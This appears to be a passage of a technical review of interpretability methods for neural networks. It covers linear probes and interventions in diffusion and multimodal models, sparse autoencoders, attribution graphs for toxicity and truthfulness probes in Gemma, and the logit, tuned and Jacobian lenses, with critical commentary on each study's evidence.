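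The comparison with the random network shows that the probes' accuracy did not come mainly from the probes themselves. The comparison with the autoencoder checked whether the layout was already easy to read from the compressed image. At step 5 it was not, although the diffusion model's probes were already close to their peak accuracy.

The layout appeared in the activations early on. A probe could outline the main object at step 2, when the decoded image still showed little but noise. In one example, a probe recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, while MiDaS couldn't do this from the partly denoised images until step 11.

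To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers shifted the foreground object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. Keeping the prompt and starting noise the same, they then adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the shifted mask, much as Li and colleagues had edited discs in Othello-GPT. They made five edits for each of the 371 test images, changing the layers in the network's second half during the first five steps. The median overlap between the object in the new image and the shifted mask was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original image.

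A similar edit to the depth map, in all the attention layers during the first three steps, reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. In a few hand-made examples, copying an object's depth values to a second place in the scene made a second object appear there. Increasing its depth moved it further into the background, sometimes making it smaller or blurred.

These are strong results because the edits visibly changed the picture, not just the probe's reading, and an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to move an object to a chosen place. But the edits weren't compared with random changes of the same size, and the same two models that produced the training labels were used to evaluate the edited images. Foreground and depth are also related, so the experiments don't establish that the model stores them separately.

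Probe accuracy also doesn't show how much an edit will change the image. The probes were about equally accurate from step 5 to step 15, but edits had a large effect on the object's position only at the beginning. Later in the process, the partly denoised image already contained the layout, and the model received that image as input at every step.

### Why labels from outside worked

Researchers chose depth and foreground as labels, just as they chose black and white in Othello. Depth and foreground probably worked so well partly because the generator needs something very close to them. A model that starts from pure noise has to settle the large shapes before the details and make parts of the picture that are far apart agree. An object's distance from the viewer affects its size, its sharpness and what it hides. Removing noise well therefore involves working out much of the scene's geometry,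 even though the model isn't trained to produce a depth map.

The labels also described the model's own output at each location, so Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg could ask for a specific new layout and measure whether the finished image had it. A class label is a single word for the whole picture and leaves most of the image unspecified. This is only a partial explanation, since nobody has compared the two kinds of label in the same model with the same kind of edit.

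Labels that describe a whole output can also yield useful directions, at least in music. *Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* trained linear probes for instruments, vocals and genre on the generator Stable Audio Open, then added the probes' directions to the generator's activations as it produced music. Steering had the strongest effect in the early layers. The paper measured success mainly by the probes' outputs, which adding their directions would be expected to change anyway. But tests with a separate audio-language model confirmed that steering could suppress a concept, and suggested that moderate steering could sometimes add one. Steering too strongly could degrade the music.

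### When probe accuracy and interventions disagree

A recent comparison of multimodal models, which handle both text and images, has less encouraging results for probes. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on images had changed how the models answer questions in plain text. Some of the models, including Chameleon and BAGEL, can also generate images, but the experiments did not involve generating any.

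For each model, the researchers took the average activation for text and subtracted the average for images. They then removed some or all of the resulting direction from the model's activations while it answered text questions, much as Elazar and colleagues had removed grammatical labels from BERT.

One set of questions is naturally answered by picturing a scene, such as whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. A control set requires only logic, such as evaluating "True and not False". In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation questions by 27.6 points and raised it on the logic questions by 5.6. The 33.2-point difference measures how specific the harm is to spatial questions. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect in that model.

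They also trained probes on a single number, how far the activation extends along this direction, to predict whether the input was a navigation question or a logic question.

| Model and direction | Probe accuracy (%) | Extra harm to spatial questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 100 | 33.2 |
| BAGEL, from images it takes in | 73 | −7.3 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54 | 30.0 |

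BAGEL has separate routes for images it takes in and images it generates, and both feed the same language-model layers. A probe could read the direction for incoming images reasonably well, but removing it had no selective effect. Removing 16 directions at once harmed the logic questions more than the spatial ones. The direction for generated images did have a selective effect, of 16.8 points. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes in images but answers in text, the direction was almost useless to the probe, and removing it was very damaging to spatial questions. (The Qwen experiment used a different pair of tasks to measure the damage.)

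Full probes, which could use the whole activation, were even less useful for choosing where to intervene. In Chameleon-7B they scored 100% at all 32 layers, because navigation and logic questions use different words, but removing the direction at layer 20 had almost no effect.

Part of the mismatch comes from the label. The direction separates text from images, while the probe had to tell two types of text question apart, so there is no strong reason why the probe's accuracy should predict the effect of removing the distinction between text and images. Zhang and colleagues also tested probes on a label closer to the spatial task, which was whether the steps in a navigation question end ahead of the starting point or behind it. These probes were right 83% to 90% of the time across ten models, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. Emu3 had the highest probe accuracy but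 answered at most 18% of the questions correctly.

In eight of the ten models, including Emu3, this probe worked best on the first layer. It seems unlikely that a model has added up all the steps by then, so the probe may rely on cues in the wording, such as how often "backward" appears. Emu3 therefore may not represent the answer, although it looks like a model that does but can't use it.

The intervention results also have a weakness. Before any edit, Chameleon-7B answered about 41% of the navigation questions and 39% of the logic questions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Many of its responses were apparently not valid answers, so removing the direction may have affected whether the model answered in the expected form, as well as how it reasoned about space.

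A failed intervention can also be misleading. In the larger Chameleon-30B, removing the text-image direction at first had no selective effect in any of 19 settings. The team then recalculated the direction from real images passed through the model in the normal way, and removing the new direction produced a 33.2-point difference. A similar recalculation for BAGEL's incoming images changed nothing, which makes that null result more convincing.

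### Measuring a layer without labels

One way to avoid choosing the wrong label is to use no label. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* measures how much of a layer's own input can be reconstructed from its output. The study examines convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image. A layer with 3×3 filters and 128 input channels reads $3 \times 3 \times 128 = 1{,}152$ numbers at each location. If it has 128 filters, it replaces them with 128 numbers. A linear decoder then tries to recover the original 1,152, and the score is

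$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{variance of the input}}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect recovery. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs inevitably loses some information, so the study compares each trained layer with a random one of the same shape. A third version, trained to make reconstruction easy, shows roughly how much a layer of that size could preserve.

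In seven of the nine networks in the main comparison, the decoder recovered the first layer's input almost perfectly but scored only 0.1 to 0.4 for the last layer (counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel). Recoverability depended less consistently on depth than on how many directions the input really varied in, relative to the number of outputs. For example, four layers of ResNet50 with the same shape scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and the one that scored 0.85 had the least varied input.

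Training made little difference on average. In 10 of 13 trained networks, including four trained on smaller image sets, the trained layers preserved slightly less of their input than random ones. The researchers then copied one property of the trained weights at a time into random layers. Copying the directions that the weights respond to usually made more of the input recoverable. Copying how strongly they respond to each direction, or how often each output is active, made less of it recoverable. These effects partly cancelled out in many networks, so a small overall difference could hide substantial changes.

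The method measures how much of its input a layer passes on, without requiring anyone to choose in advance what to look for. It doesn't show what the layer discards or whether later layers use what remains. A layer that loses 60% of its input's variance could be discarding irrelevant texture or something important. The scores also depend on the decoder, since more powerful decoders recovered more from layers that compress heavily.

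All the networks were image classifiers rather than generative models, and a classifier can discard anything that doesn't help to identify the object. A diffusion model has to predict noise or fine detail at every location, so its layers might preserve much more. The test would also need to be modified for most transformers, because each layer adds to the residual stream and much of the input passes through unchanged.

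In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram interpreted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 by training sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, on several of its layers. With photographs of cats and dogs, many features in one of the later layers each responded to a single breed, while features in the central layer responded to broader patterns, such as animals lying on a blanket. With photographs of everyday objects, the central layer had the most class-specific features instead.

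The researchers' separate multi-layer classifiers gave partly different results. They worked best on the later layer for both sets of photographs, although its advantage was much smaller for everyday objects. The measure of how class-specific a feature is may also be unreliable, because it uses the spread of the class numbers, whose order is arbitrary. Even without labels, Kim and colleagues had to choose which images to train on, and a sparse autoencoder trained only on images of pets can't reveal how the generator represents ships.

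## Toxicity and truth in Gemma 2: the circuit behind a probe and the circuit behind the next word

Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to study language models, although Kim and colleagues trained theirs on an image generator. Transcoders and attribution graphs extend the method from single activations to the computation between layers. With these tools, researchers can investigate which parts of the model produced the information a probe reads and whether the same parts also produced the next word, neither of which the probe itself shows.

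### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction from a learned dictionary and $b$ is a constant vector. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

over a large collection of ordinary activations. The squared error rewards an accurate reconstruction, and $\Omega(z)$ penalises the use of many features at once. An activation for "Paris" might become 3.1 times a direction for French cities plus 1.4 times a direction for capitals, plus a few others. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents afterwards, by reading the texts in which its value is highest. The names therefore come after training, whereas a probe needs them before.

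The loss does not reward meaningful features, though. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and describes several ways in which the dictionary can mislead. One concept may be spread over several features. A narrow feature may also take over part of a broader one, which then stays at zero even though its concept is present. Results also depend on settings. In a synthetic experiment with 128 known features, one common design recovered 98.4% of them when it allowed 20 active features per input, but only 23.4% when it allowed 50. Some measures of interpretability also give autoencoders similar scores on trained models and on models with random weights. A feature with a plausible name therefore needs testing as much as a probe does.

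### Following a layer's content into the next

A sparse autoencoder, like a probe, describes one layer at a time. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, studied the change between layers instead, in seven models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. For each token, Yoo predicted the next layer's activation from its current activation alone, using simple maps fitted to similar activations. The predicted change pointed in almost the same direction as the real one. Yoo then replaced the real activation with the predicted one. Larger prediction errors tended to change the model's output more, with average rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.91 across the models.

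Yoo concludes that the important computation is concentrated in the part the prediction misses. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because a larger error of almost any kind should disturb the output more. Random errors of the same size would have been a useful comparison. The method also doesn't identify what the missed part contains.

Transcoders give a more detailed account. A transcoder is a sparse replacement for a feed-forward block: it receives the same input and reconstructs the block's output from a few feature directions. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the output of every later block. The reconstructed output at layer $\ell'$ is

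$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = b_{\ell'} + \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell,$$

where $z_\ell$ holds the feature values at layer $\ell$ and $W^{\ell \to \ell'}$ converts them into contributions at layer $\ell'$. Without these connections, a feature that persists through ten layers could show up as ten separate features. With them, it is easier to tell whether a layer computed something afresh or passed it along, which two equal probe accuracies can't show.

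An attribution graph is built for a single prompt. Each node is one of these features that is active on the prompt, and each edge measures how strongly one feature affects another. To calculate the edges, researchers hold the attention patterns, normalisation steps and nonlinearities fixed at their values for that prompt. This makes everything between two features linear, so the influence is a product of vectors and matrices. The graph ends at one chosen number, usually the score of the predicted next token.

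Suppose a feature for insults has the value 4 and adds the vector $(1, 0)$ to the residual stream for each unit. Each unit also raises a later feature for hostility by 0.5, and that feature adds $(0, 2)$ per unit. If the chosen number is a reading along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the insult feature contributes

$$\underbrace{4 \times 0.6}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{4 \times 0.5 \times 1.6}_{\text{through hostility}} = 5.6.$$

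For a reading along $(0.8, -0.6)$, the same feature contributes $3.2 - 2.4 = 0.8$. A feature can therefore contribute a lot to one number and little to another. The small total also depends on the prompt. If the hostility feature were inactive, the insult feature would add 3.2 to this reading.

The full graph is too large to read, so researchers usually prune it, for example by keeping only the features that account for 80% of the effect on the chosen number. The calculation holds attention fixed, so it also misses any effect a feature has by changing which positions the model attends to. Researchers therefore need to intervene on the features in a graph to check that they have the predicted effects.

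### Removing the features behind a probe

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs that end at a probe's score instead of a next-token score. Their motivating example is a harassment report that quotes an insult and continues in neutral language. The model may predict "removed" as the next word, and a graph for that word might not show how the model recognised the insult.

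They trained four probes on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and on Llama-3.2-1B. The probes distinguished toxic sentences from polite rewrites, positive film reviews from negative ones, questions that require combining facts from questions about a single fact ("reasoning"), and true statements from false ones. Each used 5,000 examples per class and read the last token. The probe's direction was the difference between the two class averages, scaled to length one:

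$$\theta = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \theta \cdot x.$$

For each concept, Palit and colleagues picked the layer where the average score of the positive examples rose most steeply. They reasoned that the layer with the highest accuracy might only be carrying information that earlier layers had computed. In Gemma, this gave layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness, where the probes were 80% to 90% accurate.

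For 50 prompts per concept, the researchers then built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token. For toxicity in Gemma, about 190 features appeared only in the probe's graph, 347 only in the next-token graph, and 166 in both. The researchers removed one of these groups at a time. The table shows the probe's average score after each removal and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose top next token changed.

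| Model and concept | Score before | Probe-only features removed | Next-token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Gemma, sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Gemma, reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
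| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

For toxicity in Gemma, removing the probe-only features cut the probe's toxicity score by 60% without changing any predicted tokens. Removing the next-token-only features changed every prediction but barely affected the score. Palit and colleagues call this a double dissociation, meaning that each intervention disrupts a different function and spares the other. They conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on separable circuits.

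The separation is weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% and changed a quarter of the predictions, while removing the shared features lowered it by 93% and changed 67% of the predictions. Gemma's truthfulness score seems to depend largely on features that also help to choose the next word, which makes sense because the model often needs facts to complete a sentence.

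In Llama, the next-token results look much the same, but the probe results are weak. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Its graph had only about 11 features of its own, so there was little to remove. The sentiment probe was 63% accurate, and removing its features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. That is five times as far from zero as it started, although Palit and colleagues describe the change as a rise towards zero, so the edit must have done more than delete evidence of sentiment. The toxicity probe was much better, at 90.9%. Removing its own features lowered the score, but removing the shared features raised it.

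### What the toxicity probe was reading

The graphs also show why a probe responds to a prompt, which its accuracy can't show. In Gemma, two features from the first layer explained much of the toxicity score. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. Palit and colleagues had paired toxic sentences with polite rewrites so that the probe would have to detect harmful intent instead of keywords. But making a toxic sentence polite mostly means removing the offensive words, so the pairs probably couldn't separate intent from vocabulary. The probe may be closer to a detector of abusive vocabulary than its label suggests.

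The other probes also relied partly on the type of text. An important feature for truthfulness responds to the names of cities and countries, and many of the test statements were about cities. For sentiment, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and had nearly the same value for positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues interpret it as a marker of film-review language, but in the toxicity graphs they describe the same feature as responding to expletives and slurs. At least one of these descriptions must be incomplete. Researchers' expectations can also influence how they name features after training.

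A regression model also predicted a probe's accuracy at each layer of Gemma from the shape of the graphs, using 35 measures such as how densely the features were connected. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the actual accuracy. The correlation may be this high partly because neighbouring layers are so similar. The tests held out individual layers, so the regression could have been trained on layers 13 and 15 before predicting layer 14, and graphs for adjacent layers shared about 90% of their features from the early middle layers onwards. In a stricter test, the regression predicted accuracy for a concept it had not been trained on. The correlations were 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning in Gemma, but ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 in Llama.

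### Whether Gemma uses its toxicity features

The experiment leaves open whether Gemma uses toxicity to predict the next token, partly because of how the researchers chose the features. A feature entered the probe-only group if it mattered for the probe's score and was not among the features that mattered most for the next token. Removing such features should lower the score and have little effect on the prediction, even in a model that always uses toxicity. The interventions confirm that the graphs are fairly accurate and that there are many probe-only features, but other features, possibly the shared ones, may still carry toxicity to the output. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the probe-only features did, and it changed 38% of the predictions.

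The output measure is also narrow, because it records only whether the most likely next token changed. If removing the probe-only features had lowered the probability of "removed" from 80% to 50%, the table would still show 0%.

Other prompts could give a different answer. If the harassment report ended with "Is the quoted sentence offensive? Answer yes or no", the next word should depend on toxicity, and some probe-only features might move to the shared group. The features could also affect later text. After "removed", the model might continue with "for abusive language", and while writing those words it can use attention to retrieve information about the insult from earlier positions. A researcher could test this by removing the probe-only features, letting the model write another fifty words and counting how often it still mentions abuse. If it did so less often, that would show that the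 model uses these features, even though removing them didn't change the next token.

A null result in that experiment would also be inconclusive, because the model could have backup copies of these features. Convincing evidence that Gemma ignores them would have to rule out such backups and cover many kinds of prompt and many tokens of output. The results so far support a limited form of the first premise. On these prompts, a probe's score can fall by more than half while the next word stays the same.

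### Correct answers that the model doesn't state

The gap between a probe and the output is more puzzling when the probe finds the correct answer and the model gives the wrong one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, on 80 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The models had to answer according to short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained only on stories that agree with common sense was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' own answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time, and larger models did little better than smaller ones.

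Ding and Zhang argue that the models often encode the correct answer but fail to express it. Their best evidence comes from changing the question format, not from a probe. Qwen2.5-7B was right 98.8% of the time when asked to choose between "A causes B" and "B causes A", compared with 26.3% when asked to answer yes or no. The information was clearly available to the model's output in some form. Instruction tuning can't fully explain the gap between probe and answer, because the base model had a similar gap.

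They also took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole activation at layer 27 with the one from a matching common-sense question. This corrected 57% of the answers. This result is weaker evidence for hidden knowledge, because the copied activation probably brought the other question's answer with it. Layer 27 is near the end of the model, so an activation there should largely determine the next word.

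The probe may instead have solved the task with information that the model doesn't treat as an answer. It learned from pairs of questions, one asking whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that this label is partly confounded with the format of the question, so the probe could succeed partly by detecting how someone had phrased it. Several results fit this explanation:

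- Applying the unembedding matrix directly to intermediate layers recovered the answer with a balanced accuracy of only 50% to 58%.
- When Ding and Zhang trained a probe on one wording of the questions and tested it on another, average accuracy fell to 67%. Some pairs of wordings were at chance.
- A probe transferred to a second set of causal questions with 84% to 91% accuracy at layer 24, but only 51% to 61% at layer 16.

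A stricter set of 144 questions avoided much of the confounding by separating direct causes from correlations and shared causes. Qwen2.5-14B and a probe on it both answered every question correctly. This supports the claim that the model represents causal direction, but it can't show that the model fails to express what it represents.

Ding and Zhang calculated a probe-like direction, the main one along which activations for the paired questions differ. Removing it from layer 27 almost eliminated the difference between the model's outputs for the two questions, while removing a random direction had no clear effect. This shows that the direction affects the output, although any direction that captures most of the difference between two activations would probably do so. But moving activations along the probe-like direction did not reliably correct the answers.

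The two explanations may both be partly right. The models seem to keep track of which direction the story describes and can report it when asked, but they may not treat the story as decisive when asked whether smoking causes cancer. A further test suggests this. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B its own correct choice back as a sentence and asked the original question again, it still said "yes" only about 11% of the time. The model now had the information in plain words, so the problem can't be only that the information was hidden in an intermediate layer.

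A simpler task gives clearer evidence that a model can hold an answer it fails to produce. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign the value "apple" to one key and "banana" to a second, with filler text after each, and then ask for the first key's value. The values are ordinary words stated in the prompt, and nothing in the task conflicts with common sense. The models still often named the wrong value, apparently because they favoured the more recent one. When Qwen2.5-3B made this error, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

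Karim and colleagues describe the gap in terms of mutual information. If $V$ is the correct value, $H$ the activation and $Y$ the model's choice, they define

$$I_{\text{avail}} = I(V;H), \qquad I_{\text{used}} = I(V;Y), \qquad \eta = \frac{I_{\text{used}}}{I_{\text{avail}}}.$$

The ratio $\eta$ can't exceed 1, because the model computes its choice from the activation. If a probe's predictions carry more information about the correct value than the model's choices do, some of the information in the activation doesn't reach those choices. "Used" is defined more narrowly here than in the removal experiments, since it counts only information about the correct value that reaches the answer. A model could draw on the value for something else and still have a ratio near zero.

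At a distance of 1,024 tokens, restating the correct value close to the question raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This is a useful remedy, but it adds a new copy of the answer, so it doesn't show that the model could have used the original. The probe on the error trials is better evidence, but the final layer may contain the right value as one of several words from the prompt, without marking it as the answer in a form that the unembedding matrix turns into a high score.

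### Sparse features as classifiers

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse features make better classifiers than raw activations. They used 113 binary classification datasets, including tests of grammar, logical entailment and whether a headline had made the front page. They ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

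For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 sparse features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The competing methods used the original activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. To imitate a researcher who can choose among methods, they picked the one with the best validation score and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They did this with and without the sparse-feature probes among the options.

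With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure chose a sparse-feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected sparse features to help more in difficult conditions, so they also tried as few as two training examples, classes split as unevenly as 5% and 95%, and training sets with up to half the labels flipped. Sparse features did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. A feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

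Kantamneni and colleagues also report that several of their early conclusions in favour of sparse features did not hold against stronger baselines. When the sparse probes could use every token in the text, they beat ordinary probes limited to the last token in 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens.

Other studies also found that linear probes outperform sparse features at detecting known labels. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations, so the true features are known. Linear probes detected them with an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, compared with about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925,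 while no single sparse feature passed the study's tests for that task. Failure to find a single sparse feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing from the layer.

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model instead of a sparse autoencoder to learn features without labels. They trained it on a billion activations from a language model, then tested how well the value of a single feature or neuron could predict the label in each of the same 113 tasks. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, the best sparse feature had an average AUROC of 0.76, the best ordinary neuron 0.82 and the best neuron in the diffusion model 0.87. This is impressive for a method that saw no labels during its main training, but the diffusion model is a second network, and the language model may never compute the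 quantities its neurons represent.

All these comparisons start with a label and measure how well each method predicts it. This favours linear probes, which are trained on that label, over a dictionary that has to describe every activation. The comparisons can't test whether a method reveals features that nobody has thought to label, because training a probe and scoring a feature both require labels. In the study of line lengths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features learned without labels suggested what to probe for after the first probes had gone badly. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a supervised probe when the target is known, and see more value in sparse autoencoders for exploring a model or comparing it across many questions.

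A case from Kantamneni and colleagues falls somewhere in between. One sparse feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but it often disagreed with the labels in an established grammar dataset. Many of the sentences it flagged were ungrammatical, and by a majority vote of three language models, about 25% of the dataset's labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels, presumably because it had not learned from them. The researchers later found that an ordinary probe could also have exposed many of the errors, so the sparse feature was not essential for discovering the problem.

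Kantamneni and colleagues also caution that even a perfect list of the model's own features might improve label prediction only slightly. They suggest testing models trained on board games, where researchers know the true features. To test discovery rather than prediction, researchers would have to hide those features from the people interpreting the dictionary and count how many those people found.

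## Reading a layer through the model's own output: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

Probes and sparse autoencoders both depend on people to label what a layer represents. A lens instead translates an intermediate activation into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, so a researcher can read a layer as a ranked list of words. The vocabulary is still a fixed set of categories, but the model already uses it for its output.

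### Three translations into words

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It skips the remaining layers and applies the model's own final steps directly to the activation:

$$p^{\text{logit}}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if no later layer added anything to the residual stream. It needs no training, but it assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions for words as the last layer does. These directions change with depth, so the assumption becomes less accurate the further a layer is from the output. Lombardo and colleagues saw the lens fail in this way in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. After the words "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens at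 first ranked tokens such as "been" and "not" highly. "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

Belrose and colleagues responded in 2023 with the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer:

$$p^{\text{tuned}}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Barez and colleagues warn that this goal may hide intermediate steps, because the correction only has to match the final prediction.

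The newest of the three, the Jacobian lens, measures influence instead. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

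The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each entry measures how much one coordinate of the final vector at position $t'$ changes when one coordinate of the activation at position $t$ changes slightly. The team averaged these tables over positions, including the effects on all later positions, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix per layer, and the readout is

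$$p^{\text{Jacobian}}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The top words are those that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, on average over many contexts. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The Jacobian lens averages over many texts because a Jacobian from a single text mixes a concept's general effects with effects specific to that text. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) instead computes the Jacobian from input to output for a single text, with the model's nonlinear parts frozen at their values for that text. That Jacobian reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million, but only for that text. The Jacobian lens is far less exact for any one text, but its matrix can be reused across texts.

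All three lenses resemble the linear probe. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes how the Jacobian lens scores a word: it takes the inner product of the activation with a fixed direction for that word, then divides by a rescaling factor that is the same for every word. The lens therefore amounts to a linear probe with one label per token, but its directions are found without labeled examples.

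### A rotation between the layer and the output

Suppose a model knows two words, and its unembedding matrix gives "cat" the direction $(1, 0)$ and "dog" the direction $(0, 1)$. A middle layer holds the activation $(1, 0)$, and the remaining layers rotate every activation by 90 degrees. Leaving out normalisation, the final vector is

$$h_{\text{final}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

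and the model predicts "dog".

The logit lens compares the original activation with the two output directions. It gives "cat" a score of 1 and "dog" a score of 0, so it wrongly ranks "cat" first. The Jacobian of a rotation is the rotation matrix itself, so $J_\ell$ is the matrix above. The Jacobian lens therefore rotates the activation before scoring it and ranks "dog" first, as the model does.

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction that stands for one word at the middle layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call these directions lens vectors. Here they are $(0, -1)$ for "cat" and $(1, 0)$ for "dog", although $(1, 0)$ stands for "cat" at the output.

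### Predicting the output and influencing it

A tuned lens would learn the same rotation. The two methods differ when other positions also contribute to the output. Suppose a final score is $y = x + c$, where $x$ is a number at the position we are reading and $c$ is a number that attention later brings in from an earlier word, and that $c$ tends to equal $x$ in ordinary text. The best linear prediction of $y$ from $x$ is then $2x$, because a high $x$ usually comes with a high $c$. A tuned lens learns this kind of correction. The Jacobian lens instead measures the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$, which is 1 because changing $x$ inside the model does not change $c$.

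Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show how closely the two are related. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution and the later output is a function $f$ of the activation, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear fit from the activation to the output. Under these conditions, the Jacobian lens would be a linear regression whose targets are the model's later states instead of a researcher's labels. But real activations aren't Gaussian, and the output also depends on other positions, as in the example with $c$.

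A test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the difference. The answer was "red" and the unstated intermediate step was Mars. The Jacobian lens ranked "color" first in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 (layers are numbered by percentage of depth) it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards, skipping ahead to the answer.

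In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity, and the lens predicted the output better than the logit lens because of the bias $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. This is a reason for caution about readouts of early layers from any trained correction, including the one Lombardo and colleagues used.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which word the model should compute on the way to its answer. The Jacobian lens found these words most reliably in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and word associations, and large for the other four sets, which included arithmetic and planned rhymes. The tuned lens came last, but it was the best at predicting the model's next token through most of the network, where the Jacobian lens was the worst.

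The team that designed the lens also designed the prompts, and it chose intermediate steps that were single tokens, which suits lenses. The article on Gemma provides a small outside check. On its prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" appeared in the Jacobian lens at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar.

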